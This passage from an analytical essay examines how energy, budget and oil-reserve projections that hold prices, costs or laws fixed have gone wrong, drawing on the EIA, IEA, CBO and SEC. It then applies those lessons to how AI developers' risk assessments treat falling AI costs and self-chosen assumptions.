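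A projection's starting point can also go out of date. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its own forecasts with scenarios in the climate panel's database. For wind, the two agree well. For solar, 85% of the scenarios have costs above the median forecast. The paper attributes this to scenarios being "quickly outdated", because future solar costs depend heavily on the current cost. Both sets of figures are estimates, so it will take some years to learn which is more accurate.

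Forecasters also miss large changes. pv magazine describes a review of 40 studies of clean-energy costs, none of which predicted how steeply solar prices would fall when the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, collapsed. The research company BloombergNEF has been more accurate about the amount of solar power installed. Its early-year forecasts have been about 10% too low on average since 2011.

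### American energy projections under existing law

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, also assumes in its main projection that laws stay as they are. But when a policy has an end date, the EIA assumes it expires, while the IEA's current-policies scenario assumes it continues without becoming stricter. The two agencies can therefore get different results from the same tax credit, even though both can claim to hold policy fixed.

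The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes two errors caused by assuming that laws stay fixed. The EIA projected too little renewable energy because Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar power several times. It also usually overestimated energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of economic output, because new laws have generally reduced it. In the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* (2014), the average error for energy intensity was 10.0%, and 93.3% of the projections were too high. For total energy consumption, the average error was 6.8%, and 80.9% were too high. These figures include errors from every cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis, so the part due to fixed laws must be worked out separately.

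Shale gas is a much clearer example of projections underestimating technology. From about 2008, companies drilled longer horizontal wells and got better at fracturing the rock, and gas production grew faster than the EIA had projected in nearly all its cases. In some years production exceeded even the agency's optimistic case, which assumed plentiful supply and fast progress.

The EIA lists falling costs, better equipment, the extended tax credits and state rules as causes of its errors on wind and solar power, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Its coal projections were too high in both the mid-2010s and the 2020s, for different reasons. Cheap shale gas displaced coal in the first period, and environmental rules contributed to faster plant closures in the second. Someone who knew only that the projections were too high could easily have blamed the wrong assumption.

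Electricity prices were close to the projections or slightly below them. The EIA attributes this to unexpectedly cheap gas and renewable power, which offset rising costs elsewhere. A projection can thus be right in total while several of its parts are wrong, and accuracy of this kind gives little reason to trust the next projection.

### The budget office's current-law baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress non-partisan estimates of what the government will spend and collect. A 1985 law sets many of the rules for its baseline. The CBO generally assumes that current law continues, so temporary tax cuts end on schedule. However, it must assume that most large spending programmes, such as food stamps, continue even if their legal authority is due to expire.

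The CBO calls its baseline a neutral benchmark for judging proposals. If it assumed that Congress would extend a tax cut, the extension would appear to cost nothing, because the baseline would already include the cost. The office would also have to predict votes, which would soon draw it into party politics.

The CBO estimated that the tax and spending law Congress passed in July 2025 would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with current law. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline that assumed the expiring 2017 tax cuts would continue, and against that baseline the same measures appeared to reduce deficits. The CBO's rule limited its own assumptions but didn't stop lawmakers from choosing another baseline.

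The best-known failure of the baseline began in January 2001, when the CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion. The CBO later attributed more than two-thirds of the difference of $11.7 trillion to laws that Congress passed after the projection, and the rest mostly to the economy and to errors in its estimates. Fixed law tends to make deficits look too small, because Congress more often extends tax cuts and adds spending than the reverse. (In the late 1990s the total error ran the other way, when a strong economy helped turn projected deficits into surpluses.)

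When the CBO checks its own accuracy, it removes the effects of later laws. Measured this way, its revenue projections have on average been about 1% too high for the coming year and 5% too high for the sixth year, though individual years have been much further off. This is a fair way to judge the CBO's skill, since it never claimed to know what Congress would do. But a bondholder who wants to know how much the government will borrow needs the error that includes the effects of later laws, which is larger.

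Some people did treat the 2001 baseline as a forecast. That January, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators that the government might run out of debt to repay, and gave this as a reason to cut taxes. Congress cut taxes a few months later, which helped eliminate the projected surpluses. The projection was useful for deciding whether to cut taxes, provided that everyone remembered it assumed no cuts.

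### Oil reserves at last year's price

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed oil companies to report their proved reserves, roughly the oil they can be reasonably certain of extracting at a profit under existing conditions. To decide what is profitable, companies must use the average of the prices on the first day of each of the previous 12 months, unless a contract sets the price. To value the reserves, they must also convert future income into today's money at the 10% discount rate fixed by accounting rules.

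These rules stop managers from making a poor oilfield look valuable by predicting that oil will soon be expensive. They also make companies comparable, because they all use the same market prices. Until the end of 2009, companies used the price on the last day of the year, which could be far from typical for that year. In 2008, oil passed $140 a barrel in July but finished the year near $45.

The annual average is steadier, but it reacts slowly. The main type of US crude averaged about $95 a barrel in 2014, although the price had dropped to about $53 by the end of December. The 2015 average was about $50, so using the 2014 average as a forecast for 2015 gave a figure 90% too high. The average was about $40 in 2020 and $67 in 2021, so the same method gave a forecast for 2021 that was about 40% too low.

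An error in price can cause a much larger error in value. If a barrel costs $40 to extract (an invented but plausible figure), the company makes $55 on it at a price of $95 and $10 at a price of $50, so assuming $95 when the price is actually $50 overstates the oil's value more than fivefold. Low prices can also reduce a company's proved reserves even though the oil is still in the ground. ExxonMobil removed about 3.5 billion barrels at Kearl, a Canadian oil-sands project, from its proved reserves for 2016 because prices had been too low, and said that they could qualify again if prices recovered. Proved reserves therefore depend on price and do not measure all the oil a company will ever produce.

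Unlike the solar projections, the SEC's convention of fixing a recent price has no consistent bias. Way and colleagues find that fossil-fuel prices, after inflation, are much the same as 140 years ago. Over periods of up to about a decade, they behave roughly like a random walk, in which the next change is as likely to be up as down, so a recent price is about as good a guess as any. The cost of solar power has been falling for decades, so a projection that holds it fixed will nearly always be too high, and by more each year.

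### "Not a forecast" as a defence

The energy agencies' standard answer to complaints about their record is that they describe possible futures rather than predict the future. The EIA wrote in 2008, in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, that its projections are "not statements of what will happen but of what might happen". Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, said in 2025 that the agency assigns no probabilities to its scenarios: "We just put the scenarios on the table."

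When a scenario comes without a probability, readers tend to supply one. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, wrote that under current policies the IEA "expects" oil demand to reach 113 million barrels a day. Bousso wrote that the same scenario "appears to be the base scenario". The IEA's 2025 outlook presents the current-policies scenario first, as Evans and Nam point out, and this order made the mistake easier.

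The defence that a result is only a projection is sound when the assumed conditions don't hold. If Congress passes a law that the CBO assumed it would not pass, the CBO has made no mistake. But the defence doesn't cover errors that would remain even if every condition held. A modeller who assumes strong climate policy, and still projects solar costs several times too high, has misjudged the technology.

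Way and colleagues show that a conditional forecast can still be tested. They state what solar power will cost if production reaches a given level, with a range of likely error. Earlier researchers had tested the method on past data for 50 technologies, making roughly 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead with only the information available at the time. The actual errors closely matched those the method predicted. When an agency publishes scenarios without an error range, they are much harder to prove wrong, and readers have less reason to rely on them.

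### How far the record applies to AI

Risk assessments that assume fixed AI costs are likely to err in the same direction as solar projections did, by overestimating later costs. The cost of running AI models at a given level of performance has a strong downward trend, like the cost of solar power and unlike the price of oil, but it falls far faster than solar costs did. If it falls between threefold and tenfold a year, it takes about 9 to 18 months to match the fivefold decline in solar costs over the 2010s. A year-old solar cost was typically 18% too high in that decade, which is tolerable in an annual outlook. A year-old AI cost would be three to ten times too high, although the resulting estimate of risk could be off by much less.

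The solar record also suggests that a small allowance for progress may not be enough. The modellers who assumed 2.6% a year probably thought they were being careful, since it can seem prudent in energy planning not to count on technology that doesn't exist yet. But when progress helps attackers, doing the same in a risk assessment understates the danger, so the prudent assumption there is usually faster progress.

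The record of projections that assume laws won't change is a weaker guide for AI. American energy laws pushed in much the same direction for decades, which made the EIA's error fairly predictable, until Congress reversed some of them in 2025. Rules and defences for AI have a much shorter history, and no comparable record shows whether assessments that hold them fixed usually overstate or understate the risk.

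A convention that limits the preparer's discretion makes sense for AI too, since developers want their models to look safe much as oil companies want their fields to look valuable. But Congress and the SEC impose their rules on the people who prepare the figures, whereas an AI developer mostly chooses its own fixed assumptions and can change them when it rewrites its policy. The developer has therefore given up much less discretion than an oil company has. The SEC also lets companies add a table showing their reserves at other prices. An outside body could ask AI developers for something similar, such as one risk estimate at today's costs and another at a tenth of them.

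The largest difference between energy projections and AI risk assessments is how much a correction can fix. The IEA could revise its figure for American renewables within a year, and ExxonMobil can put its barrels back in the accounts. Someone who builds a refinery because of a bad projection will own it for decades, but a better projection can prevent the next one from being built. A corrected AI risk assessment can't undo a successful biological attack or recall a model whose weights are public. Errors as large as those energy planners routinely accept could therefore be unacceptable in AI, particularly if they understate the risk.

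The EIA also learned about its biases by comparing decades of projections with new outcomes every year. Assessors of AI catastrophes can't count on a regular supply of outcomes, but they do get new prices and test results every few months. The EIA now publishes a file of its projections since 2005, including most of its alternative cases, so that others can compare them with what happened. AI developers could do the same for their assumptions about costs and capabilities, which can be checked without waiting for a disaster.
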